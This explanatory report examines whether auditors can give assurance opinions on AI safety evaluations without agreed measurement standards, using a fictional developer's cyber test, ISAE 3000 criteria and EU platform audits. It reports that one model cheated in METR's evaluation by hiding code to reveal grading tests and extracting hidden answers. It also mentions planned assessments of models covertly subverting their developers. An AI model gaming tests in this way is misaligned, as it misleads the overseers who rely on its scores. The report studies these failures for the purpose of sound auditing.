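# Third-party assurance of AI safety evaluations: what an audit opinion can establish without agreed measurement standards

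## What is an assurance opinion on an AI safety evaluation?

An assurance opinion is an independent party's written conclusion on whether someone else's statement is free of material error, judged against stated criteria. An error is material if it could change a decision that a reader bases on the statement. Accountants give such opinions on company accounts, greenhouse gas figures, internal controls and compliance with the law. An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers run these tests to judge a risk, then publish claims based on the results, for instance that a new model's hacking skill is below the level at which the developer's own policy calls for extra safeguards. Whether an auditor can vouch for such a claim depends on exactly what the developer is claiming and whether there is an agreed way to measure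 it.

The question became pressing in 2026. That summer OpenAI's AI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), and on 12 September the head of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of this kind. Executives of six companies nonetheless pledged at the White House on 29 September to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The company also acknowledged in a statement that there are no standards for embedded evaluations (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety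 program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### How a test becomes a claim

A safety evaluation starts with a set of tasks. In a test of hacking ability, each task might be a small, deliberately vulnerable computer system in which the model must find a hidden string of text. Testing software, often called a harness, gives the model the task and tools such as a command line, then records what it does. The evaluator (whoever runs the tests, inside or outside the developer) must also decide how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed, including which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow, and whether to train the model further for the test. This effort is called elicitation, and it matters a good deal because a model that fails a task once may solve it on the tenth attempt. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, then marks each task as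 solved or unsolved. The score is the share of tasks solved.

Choices at every step can change that score. OpenAI (2026) explained that some cyber evaluations run with lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, so the tested configuration differs from the one the public uses. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

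A score is informative about safety only when someone compares it with a threshold. Developers do this under a safety framework, a published policy that names capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that stays below the threshold does not trigger the second stage, so the result of the first test can matter a great deal.

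The discussion from here on uses a made-up case. Larkfield, a developer, has trained a model called Lark. Larkfield publishes a statement that Lark solved 62 of 200 cyber tasks (31%), that the threshold in Larkfield's safety framework is 50%, and that Lark is therefore safe to release. Larkfield hires an auditor to give an opinion on the statement.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

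The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the general rules for such work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on almost anything other than historical financial information. Auditors who are not accountants may also use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. A separate standard replaces it for sustainability reports on periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Sustainability Assurance*, 2025), but this does not affect a statement like Larkfield's.

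Under the framework that accompanies the standard, an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report.

The parties are the organisation responsible for the subject matter, the auditor (whom the IAASB calls the "practitioner") and the intended users, who will make decisions based on the information. Larkfield is responsible for Lark, and the users might be customers, insurers or a regulator. Larkfield also ran the tests and is paying the auditor. The IAASB allows one organisation to do all three, but the auditor cannot be the responsible party, the client or a user. Larkfield may be one of the users of the opinion but not the only one, because the opinion is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

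The subject matter is Lark's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A subject matter is appropriate only if it is identifiable and can be measured consistently against the criteria, and this condition still applies when the auditor offers a lower level of assurance. A factory's capacity would normally meet the condition, but it is much less obvious that "ability to carry out cyberattacks" does. Much of the difficulty with AI evaluations comes from this problem.

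Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, such as financial reporting rules for company accounts. Larkfield's criteria would have to specify at least which tasks belong in the set, how many attempts Lark gets, what counts as a solution and where the threshold lies. The IAASB expects criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models), so Larkfield has no shared criteria to adopt.

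Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. An auditor may inspect records, observe a procedure, recalculate a figure, repeat a test, seek confirmation from outsiders, look for odd patterns in the data, or question staff. The IAASB generally treats what an auditor observes directly as more reliable than what the auditor learns by asking, and a record written at the time as more reliable than a later oral account. Even good evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

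In the written report, the auditor words the conclusion to reflect how much work supports it. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor expresses it positively ("in our opinion the statement is fairly stated"). Limited assurance requires less work and provides lower confidence, and the auditor expresses it negatively ("nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material error).

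### The model and the statement about the model

In the IAASB's terms, Lark is the "underlying subject matter" and Larkfield's statement about Lark is the "subject matter information", meaning the outcome of measuring Lark against the criteria. The auditor gathers evidence about this outcome. A misstatement is a difference between what the developer reported and what a proper application of the criteria would have given.

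It follows that two quite different numbers can both be fairly stated. The IAASB's own illustration is customer satisfaction: one company might count the complaints that it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases over three months. Larkfield could likewise allow Lark one attempt at each task, or ten. The score could differ greatly between the two, and an auditor could find no error in either, so long as Larkfield had applied the rule that it disclosed. A reader who took such an opinion as a finding about how well Lark can hack would be reading too much into it. (An auditor should of course ask whether the rule was a suitable one in the first place.)

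An auditor can also measure the subject matter itself and then give a conclusion on the result, which the IAASB calls a direct engagement. If someone else does the measuring and the auditor gives only the conclusion, the IAASB calls it an attestation engagement. If Larkfield's auditor ran the 200 tasks itself, the engagement would be direct, even if Larkfield later adopted the score as its own.

Direct measurement is the stronger option for AI in one respect, because the developer no longer controls the testing. But although the auditor remains independent of Larkfield and of Lark, it is not independent of the score, as the IAASB concedes, because it produced the score. The auditor must therefore test its own measurement as hard as it would test a client's. In the IAASB's greenhouse gas example, a person who merely compiles an emissions statement would not check the calibration of the monitoring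 devices, but an auditor in a direct engagement would, where relevant. For Lark, the auditor would similarly run known correct and incorrect solutions through the harness and check whether the grader marks them properly.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of an outsider making its own measurements. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, let it see the models' raw written reasoning, and supplied updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve the published post. METR called the work an independent external evaluation, which seems the right name. An auditor under ISAE 3000 has sole responsibility for the conclusion, and a client's right to approve the text would be in tension with that responsibility.

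### Audits and their neighbours

People use the terms for outside scrutiny of AI loosely. The White House pledge of "an independent external auditor or evaluator" treats auditors and evaluators as substitutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that either confirm the developer's claims or add evidence to them, so the term covers both checking an existing number and producing a new one.

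*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and audit more carefully. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party. It provides assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. The table adds certification and agreed-upon procedures, and applies each term to Larkfield.

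| Kind of work | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures the model or analyses the developer's practices | A security firm runs its own hacking tasks on Lark and reports a score |
| Verification | Confirms or refutes one specific claim | A specialist checks that the version of Lark under test is the version on sale |
| Audit | Gathers evidence on a statement, or on compliance with a standard, and gives a conclusion | An auditor concludes that the 31% is fairly stated under Larkfield's published test rules |
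| Certification | Issues a certificate that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard | A certification body certifies Larkfield's information security management against ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the facts, without a conclusion | An accountant compares 200 test logs with Larkfield's spreadsheet and reports that 198 match |

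Agreed-upon procedures are the easiest of these to mistake for an audit, since both may involve an accountant going through logs. They differ in what the accountant must do after finding a problem. The accountant in the table only has to report the two mismatches. An auditor is responsible for deciding how far to look, so an auditor who found the same mismatches would have to consider how they affected the 31% and might need to do more work before reaching a conclusion. The IAASB tells practitioners whose work is not assurance to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately in their reports. A fair amount of what is now called AI auditing would probably need another name under that rule.

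An evaluator may learn things about a model that no examination of the developer's paperwork could reveal. But the evaluator has to test the model under whatever conditions it can obtain. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capability, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although the two had agreed on five. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio disclosed all this and cut the scope of its assessment.

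Brundage and colleagues want audits to include both evaluation and verification, based on deep access to non-public information, because public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the developer softened or withheld a negative finding. Nobody outside Larkfield, for example, can tell from its statement how many attempts Lark had at each task, or whether the company ran the whole set twice and published the lower score.

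### Four claims in one statement

Larkfield's statement contains four claims, and an auditor would need different evidence for each.

The record claim is that Larkfield carried out the evaluation as it described, running 200 tasks on the version of Lark it means to release, with the tools and number of attempts it disclosed. The auditor can check this mostly from documents, by inspecting the logs, comparing the model file in the test with the one in the product, and searching for runs that Larkfield started but left out.

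The result claim is that the evaluation produced 62 successes. The auditor can check this by recounting, marking a sample of attempts again, or re-running some of the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum calls re-running replication testing, and reports that it often reveals subtle problems, including errors in the original implementation and biases in the scoring. The results need not match exactly, because a model may respond differently to the same task on different runs, so a second run with 59 successes would not refute Larkfield's claim.

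Materiality also helps in assessing the result claim. Lark would have needed 100 successes to reach the threshold. Marking errors alone would change the outcome only if the grader had wrongly failed at least 38 of the 138 tasks marked unsolved, more than a quarter. Three such errors would raise the score to 32.5% and would not change the release decision.

The capability claim is that 31% shows how well Lark can hack. Even perfect logs and a perfect count would not establish this. The auditor would need people who understand both hacking and testing to judge whether the tasks measure the right skill (construct validity). The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player hunts for hidden text, and which may test puzzle-solving more than real offensive ability. The score also depends on elicitation. A single attempt with basic tools shows what Lark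 did under those conditions, but the threshold is meant to detect what it could do when used by a determined attacker. A second evaluator with different tasks and stronger tools could supply useful evidence. Even then, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, it is very hard to be sure that results are informative outside the test setting.

The safety claim is that the risk of releasing Lark is acceptable. An auditor can easily confirm that Larkfield's framework sets a threshold of 50% and that 31% is below it. If the capability claim holds, this establishes that Larkfield complied with its own policy, but not that a model at 49% would be harmless. That depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, what damage the unsolved tasks represent, and why Larkfield chose 50%. The evidence for the safety claim is largely argument. In what the Frontier Model Forum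 calls a holistic review, assessors trace the developer's reasoning from test results to conclusion and look for common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. If Larkfield tested the wrong version of Lark, the score is weak evidence about the product, even if it was calculated correctly. But confirming the earlier claims does not establish the later ones. An auditor who has checked every log has learned almost nothing about whether 50% was a sensible threshold. If the auditor concludes that "Larkfield's statement is fairly stated" without specifying which claims the opinion covers, readers may assume that it covers the last one.

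At least one real assessment already divides a safety claim into parts. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Assessors can look for attempts during internal use in OpenAI's monitoring data. That data won't show what training incentivised, so they will have to infer this from the training data and the models' behaviour. If the reasoning behind subversion is not detectable, finding no attempts in the monitoring data is weak evidence that no model attempted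 it.

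## Can there be an opinion without an agreed standard?

A sceptic could object that Larkfield's auditor should never have taken the job. The objection has four premises:

1. An assurance opinion compares something with criteria.
2. Those criteria must be suitable.
3. Suitable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results.
4. AI safety evaluation has no such criteria.

If all four premises are true, nobody can give an assurance opinion on an AI safety evaluation. The first three come almost directly from ISAE 3000, so the objection is serious. Whether it succeeds depends on how much consistency the standard requires and whether criteria can be suitable without being agreed.

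### What an auditor must settle before accepting

The first premise is true by definition. The IAASB also says that vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of one individual's experiences do not count as criteria. A well-known hacker who spent a week with Lark and was unimpressed may have learned something useful, but an auditor could not measure Larkfield's statement against that impression.

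The second premise is also sound. Before accepting the work, the auditor must decide whether the criteria are suitable and will be available to the intended users. If either condition fails and the client will not fix it, the auditor must decline unless the law requires acceptance. In that case, the report cannot claim to follow the IAASB's standards. This exception could well matter for AI, because El Filali and Bedar (2026) found in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that regulators in the EU and the United States call for evaluation without specifying benchmarks, metrics or methods.

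Offering limited assurance instead would not help, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. An auditor who discovers during the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

### Agreed criteria and suitable criteria

The sceptic's third premise is the first to claim too much. Reliability is one of the five characteristics of suitable criteria, and the IAASB defines it as allowing reasonably consistent measurement "when used in similar circumstances by different practitioners". This requires consistency among people who use the same criteria, but it does not require everyone in a field to use the same ones, or rival criteria to give matching answers. If two auditors follow Larkfield's rules and both get about 31%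 for Lark, the rules are reliable, even if a third auditor follows another developer's rules and gets twice that.

The objection works only if premise 4 means that nobody has written rules precise enough for two people to follow in the same way. The usual evidence for it is only that nobody has agreed on the rules. The IAASB treats agreement as separate from precision. It calls criteria "established" if they are in law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process, and it presumes that such criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users and nothing indicates otherwise. It also accepts criteria that are published in journals, sold commercially, or written by a company for a single engagement. If a company writes its own criteria, they are not presumed suitable, so the auditor has to show that they are.

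Internally developed criteria are fairly common in assurance. Guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists them for anti-bribery procedures, management processes and performance indicators, among other subjects. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, takes a similar position in *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018). A performance measure unique to one company may change how much checking the auditor does before accepting an engagement, but it is not in itself a reason to refuse.

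### The 50% threshold and the five characteristics

None of this helps Larkfield unless its own criteria are suitable. As published, its main criterion is a single line requiring extra safeguards for any model that solves 50% or more of Larkfield's 200 cyber tasks. An auditor would have to test that criterion against each of the five characteristics.

*Relevance.* Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. An insurer wants to know whether Lark makes a costly attack more likely. The 50% figure would help if Larkfield could show that models start to make such attacks easier at around that score, or if it had tested human hackers of known skill on the same tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation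 and Science, recommends baselines of this sort because a bare percentage does not show whether a performance is strong or poor. Larkfield has published no baseline and no reason for choosing 50%. The threshold therefore fails on relevance to safety, although it is relevant to the narrower question of whether Larkfield followed its own policy.

Criteria are *complete* if they do not leave out factors that could affect users' decisions. Larkfield's line is plainly incomplete because it omits the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget for each task, whether Lark's safeguards were switched on, and what happens if Lark cheats.

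The same omissions make the threshold unreliable. Suppose that Lark always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 96, and solves each of the other 84 half the time. With one attempt at each task, it solves about 62, or 31%. If it gets ten attempts at each task and needs only one success, it solves nearly all of the 84 and scores 52%. An auditor who allowed one attempt would report that Lark is below the threshold, and an auditor who allowed ten would report that it is above, though both followed Larkfield's rule. ICAEW suggests a test for cases like this, which it applies to laws and regulations. If two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared", the rule is probably too vague to serve as criteria.

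*Neutrality.* Under the IAASB's definition, neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias. Larkfield chose the tasks and the threshold, and it gains from a low score, but its criteria could still meet this definition because a company can write a fair rule for itself. The auditor would want to know whether Larkfield set the threshold before it saw Lark's results, and whether it dropped any tasks. A threshold set a year before Lark existed might still be too generous, but Larkfield could not have fitted it to Lark's results. The published statement gives no dates, so the auditor cannot conclude from it that the threshold is neutral.

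*Understandability.* ICAEW describes understandable criteria as ones that lead to conclusions without significantly different interpretations. The 50% threshold doesn't meet that description for general readers, because a customer might take Lark's 31% to mean that it succeeds in 31% of attacks on real companies. A paragraph describing the tasks would probably fix this.

### Judging a developer by its own rules

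Larkfield can fix several of these failures by writing more down. The main reply to the sceptic is that an auditor may judge a developer against the developer's own criteria, provided that they are suitable and that readers can see them. Brown (2026) makes this case at length in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, arguing that ISAE 3000 already supplies the structure for auditing AI systems and that the bottleneck is suitable criteria for technical claims. Brown works at BABL AI, an AI audit firm, so he has an interest in the framework being ready for use, but he reads the standard correctly on this point. He also concedes that the auditor carries more of the burden when criteria are new, as in audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where each firm developed some of its own.

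Larkfield would write what accountants call a basis of preparation, a document that explains how it applied a general rule to its own case. The document might specify one attempt at each task, a fixed list of tools and a fixed computing budget. It would also have to explain how the grader works, count cheating as failure and include every completed run in the score. Two auditors who followed it should get similar scores for Lark. Under ICAEW's guidance, the opinion would then refer to both the general rule (here, Larkfield's safety framework) and the basis of preparation as its criteria.

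The claim would have to omit the words "therefore safe to release". In Brown's parallel example, nobody can audit the claim that a system "is fair", but an auditor can check whether its selection rates for different groups fall within a stated tolerance. The IAASB allows an auditor to give an opinion on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. So an auditor could conclude that Lark scored 31% under Larkfield's rules, below Larkfield's threshold, without giving an opinion on whether Lark is safe.

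A company can also hide unfavourable results by narrowing what the auditor reports on. The IAASB suggests that an auditor asked to report on one part of a subject should consider whether that part is likely to meet users' needs, and whether the company is leaving out more significant, less favourable results. If Larkfield had also tested Lark on finding unknown flaws in widely used software, with alarming results, an opinion on the 200 tasks alone could do more harm than good.

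Users need access to the criteria, but if Larkfield publishes its 200 tasks, future models may train on them and score higher without being any better at hacking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rules and the method for choosing tasks, and show the tasks only to the auditor. The auditor would then have to judge whether readers could understand from what was published how Larkfield measured Lark.

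Even with all this done, relevance and neutrality suffer. An insurer that wants to compare Lark with a rival model learns little from a score produced under rules that only Larkfield uses. The more narrowly Larkfield words its claim, the easier the claim is to assure, but the less anyone outside the company needs it. As for neutrality, "one attempt at each task" is a clear rule that any auditor can apply, but it also keeps Lark under 50%. Larkfield still chooses the rule, although writing it down makes that choice visible.

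The auditor has some defences. Under the IAASB's guidance, criteria written for one engagement are unsuitable if the result misleads the intended users. The auditor should consider who chose the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them, and it is desirable for the users or the client to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. This acknowledgement works well as a safeguard when the user is one bank or one regulator. It is much weaker for a statement on a public website, because no one can acknowledge anything on behalf of every reader, and an acknowledgement from Larkfield, as the client, would add very little. In that case, the auditor could reasonably insist that Larkfield publish the ten-attempt score beside the single-attempt one.

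### How far scoring rules can move a result

Lark's jump from 31% to 52% is invented, but results in real evaluations have shifted by more. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for marking, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

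METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

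This is good evidence for the sceptic, but it doesn't quite support premise 4 as it stands. A written rule can settle how to treat cheating, and METR had one. Detecting cheating is harder, because two careful reviewers could read the same record of a model's work and disagree about whether the model found a clever solution or exploited a bug. Even under METR's standard rule, then, reliability depends partly on how consistently reviewers judge such cases. A basis of preparation for Lark would need worked examples of what counts as cheating, and the auditor would need to check how often two reviewers agree.

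The second case involves no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model must work out for itself. It is not a safety evaluation, but the same testing problem arises. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

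The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The same tripling would raise Lark's score from 31% to 93%.

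Unlike METR, ARC Prize could stand behind its numbers. Both scores come from defined software, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that a result may come from either harness. An auditor could probably call both fairly stated. The problem arose when people quoted the scores without naming the harness. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged that it had made this comparison.

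The relevant score depends on the decision. The score from a shared harness is better for comparing models. For a danger threshold, the higher score is usually more informative, since an attacker can use whichever software works best. Larkfield could therefore follow a disclosed, reliable rule exactly and still report the less relevant of two available scores.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

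Even if Larkfield fixes its harness, its number of attempts and its rule on cheating, there is still some doubt about what the 31% measures. Brown notes that auditors have not settled how many runs make a sufficient sample when a system's output varies between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report also known as NIST AI 800-3, supplies part of the answer by separating two quantities that evaluators often run together. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the test.

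Lark's benchmark accuracy is its average chance of success across Larkfield's 200 tasks. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance of success across all hacking tasks of that kind, including those Larkfield never wrote. The best estimate of both may be 31%, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain. The only source of error in the benchmark estimate is that Lark might do better or worse on the same tasks next time. The generalized estimate could also be off because Larkfield might have picked 200 easier or harder tasks.

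The invented figures from earlier show the size of the difference. Of the 200 tasks, only the 84 that Lark solves half the time can have different results from run to run. The variance in the number solved is therefore 84 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 21, which gives a standard error of √21 ÷ 200, or 2.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either side of 31%. The usual formula for a percentage, √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200), gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of 6.4 points either side. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this second method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

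Running each task ten times and averaging the results would shrink Lark's benchmark interval to about 1.4 points either side. The generalized interval would shrink only to about 4.8 points, because repeating the same tasks provides no information about the ones Larkfield left out. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks and showed that a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, can often narrow the interval further. This method needs more assumptions about the data, although an evaluator can check some of them. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

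An auditor can use this distinction to decide which claim a number supports. The result claim, that the evaluation produced 62 successes, needs at most benchmark accuracy. Any claim about how well Lark can hack needs at least generalized accuracy, which requires the 200 tasks to resemble a fair sample from some wider class. If Larkfield's staff wrote whatever tasks came to mind, the interval rests on an untested assumption. NIST wants evaluators to disclose such assumptions. Even a perfect sample of similar tasks would not show that the tasks resemble real attacks, which is the question of construct validity.

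In Lark's case, sampling error matters less than the choice of rules. An interval of 6.4 points puts the upper limit at about 37%, well below the 50% threshold, but changing the number of attempts took Lark over it. A developer that reports a confidence interval but not its rules on attempts leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

### The standards available in late 2026

Premise 4 is partly a factual claim about which standards exist. More exist than the sceptic might expect, but most do not govern measurement in the way an auditor needs.

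| Document or programme | Status | What it governs | What it leaves open for Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard | Management of AI within an organisation | How Lark behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published standard | Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | How Lark behaves |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; public draft in January 2026 | Running automated benchmarks and reporting results | The scoring rules and the threshold |
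| NIST AI 800-3 | Published report, February 2026 | Statistical analysis of results | The tasks, the effort and the threshold |
| International Network guidance | Best practice, July 2026 | Running automated evaluations | Tests of agents and interpretation of results |
| NIST's AITE programme | Announced in July 2026 | Measurement on common hidden data | What score is acceptable |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Framework, August 2026 | The structure of an assessment | Most of the detail |

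Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a conforming system for managing AI. Brown observes that such a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. The standard may not work as criteria for auditing the management itself, either. ICAEW does not regard ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, as suitable on its own, and wants it turned into specific control objectives for the company in question. The same presumably applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

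The main document on reporting is NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. When NIST published the draft, it acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft but leaves out tests of safeguards, of what models tend to do, and of how much they help human users. It also leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), such as Lark's cyber test, although it considers that many of its practices apply to them too.

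Even within its scope, the guidance mostly leaves choices to evaluators, provided they justify and record them. These include the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards are on. Two evaluators could follow all of it and still report 31% and 52% for Lark, so by ICAEW's test it is too open to serve as criteria by itself. It would work better as a checklist for Larkfield's basis of preparation, though following some of its advice would make the score less precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators use 70 to 80% of tasks for tuning prompts and settings and keep 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. With 200 tasks, Larkfield would have only 40 to 60 for the final score. At 50 tasks, a score of 31% has an interval of about 13 points either side.

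NIST (2026) intends its TEVV-Athlon to be adaptable and customisable across many kinds of AI system, which likewise makes it useful for planning an assessment but weak as a source of criteria. The AITE programme comes closest to what the sceptic has in mind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST will provide common data, metrics and scoring, and will keep the test data away from developers. If someone built a similar programme for cyber capability through a transparent process, Larkfield's auditor might have established criteria for the score, although the 50% threshold would still be Larkfield's own.

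## How have audits fared elsewhere when the measures were unsettled?

Auditors of company accounts, greenhouse gas emissions and the conduct of social media platforms have all started work before anyone had settled the criteria, as Larkfield's auditor would. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the influential argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors who lack an accepted measure of outcomes turn to the management systems that are supposed to produce them. People disagree about how to measure good teaching or good medical care, but an auditor can inspect policies, sign-offs and minutes. Organisations then produce more of this paperwork, partly for the auditor's benefit, and outsiders are reassured by an orderly system without learning much about its results.

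If Power is right, Larkfield's auditor would end up reporting that a qualified committee had reviewed the cyber tests and recorded its decision, but readers would still not know how well Lark can hack.

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Some of the audited duties are simple, such as publishing a point of contact. Others are open-ended. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that these duties have no settled benchmarks.

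*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits. For each duty, the auditor must conclude with reasonable assurance that the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot reach that level of assurance must explain why. In explaining the rules, the European Commission said it wanted the highest level of rigour, though it could have asked for limited assurance in such a new field.

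Under the regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor doubts, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Under a rule like this, an auditor who thought Larkfield's 50% threshold too generous would pass Larkfield and put the doubt in a comment. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reads the regulation more narrowly. He argues that auditors may borrow a platform's metrics but must decide for themselves what the law requires, because otherwise they assess compliance with the platform's interpretation of the law. That is probably the better reading of the DSA, which requires an assessment of compliance with its own duties, but the regulation's wording gives auditors considerable room to justify the easier course of accepting the platform's benchmarks.

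Most of the first 19 audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which appeared in late 2024, relied on the companies' own definitions of vague legal terms. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and, where one existed, "management's definition" of a vague term. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of user complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The definitions are precise enough that two auditors would apply a 72-hour limit in the same way, but EY gave readers no view on whether 72 hours is timely.

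Auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared EY's 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. One duty bars platforms from using profiling to target adverts at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not count as a minor. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or accuracy figure.

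Another duty concerns users' control over recommendations. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, whereas at Meta it confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audited period. Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who admitted limitations gave worse conclusions, while claims without supporting evidence received positive ones. Four reports from two firms cannot establish a general pattern, and the researchers saw only the public versions. But differences between the YouTube and TikTok reports may reflect the auditors rather than the platforms.

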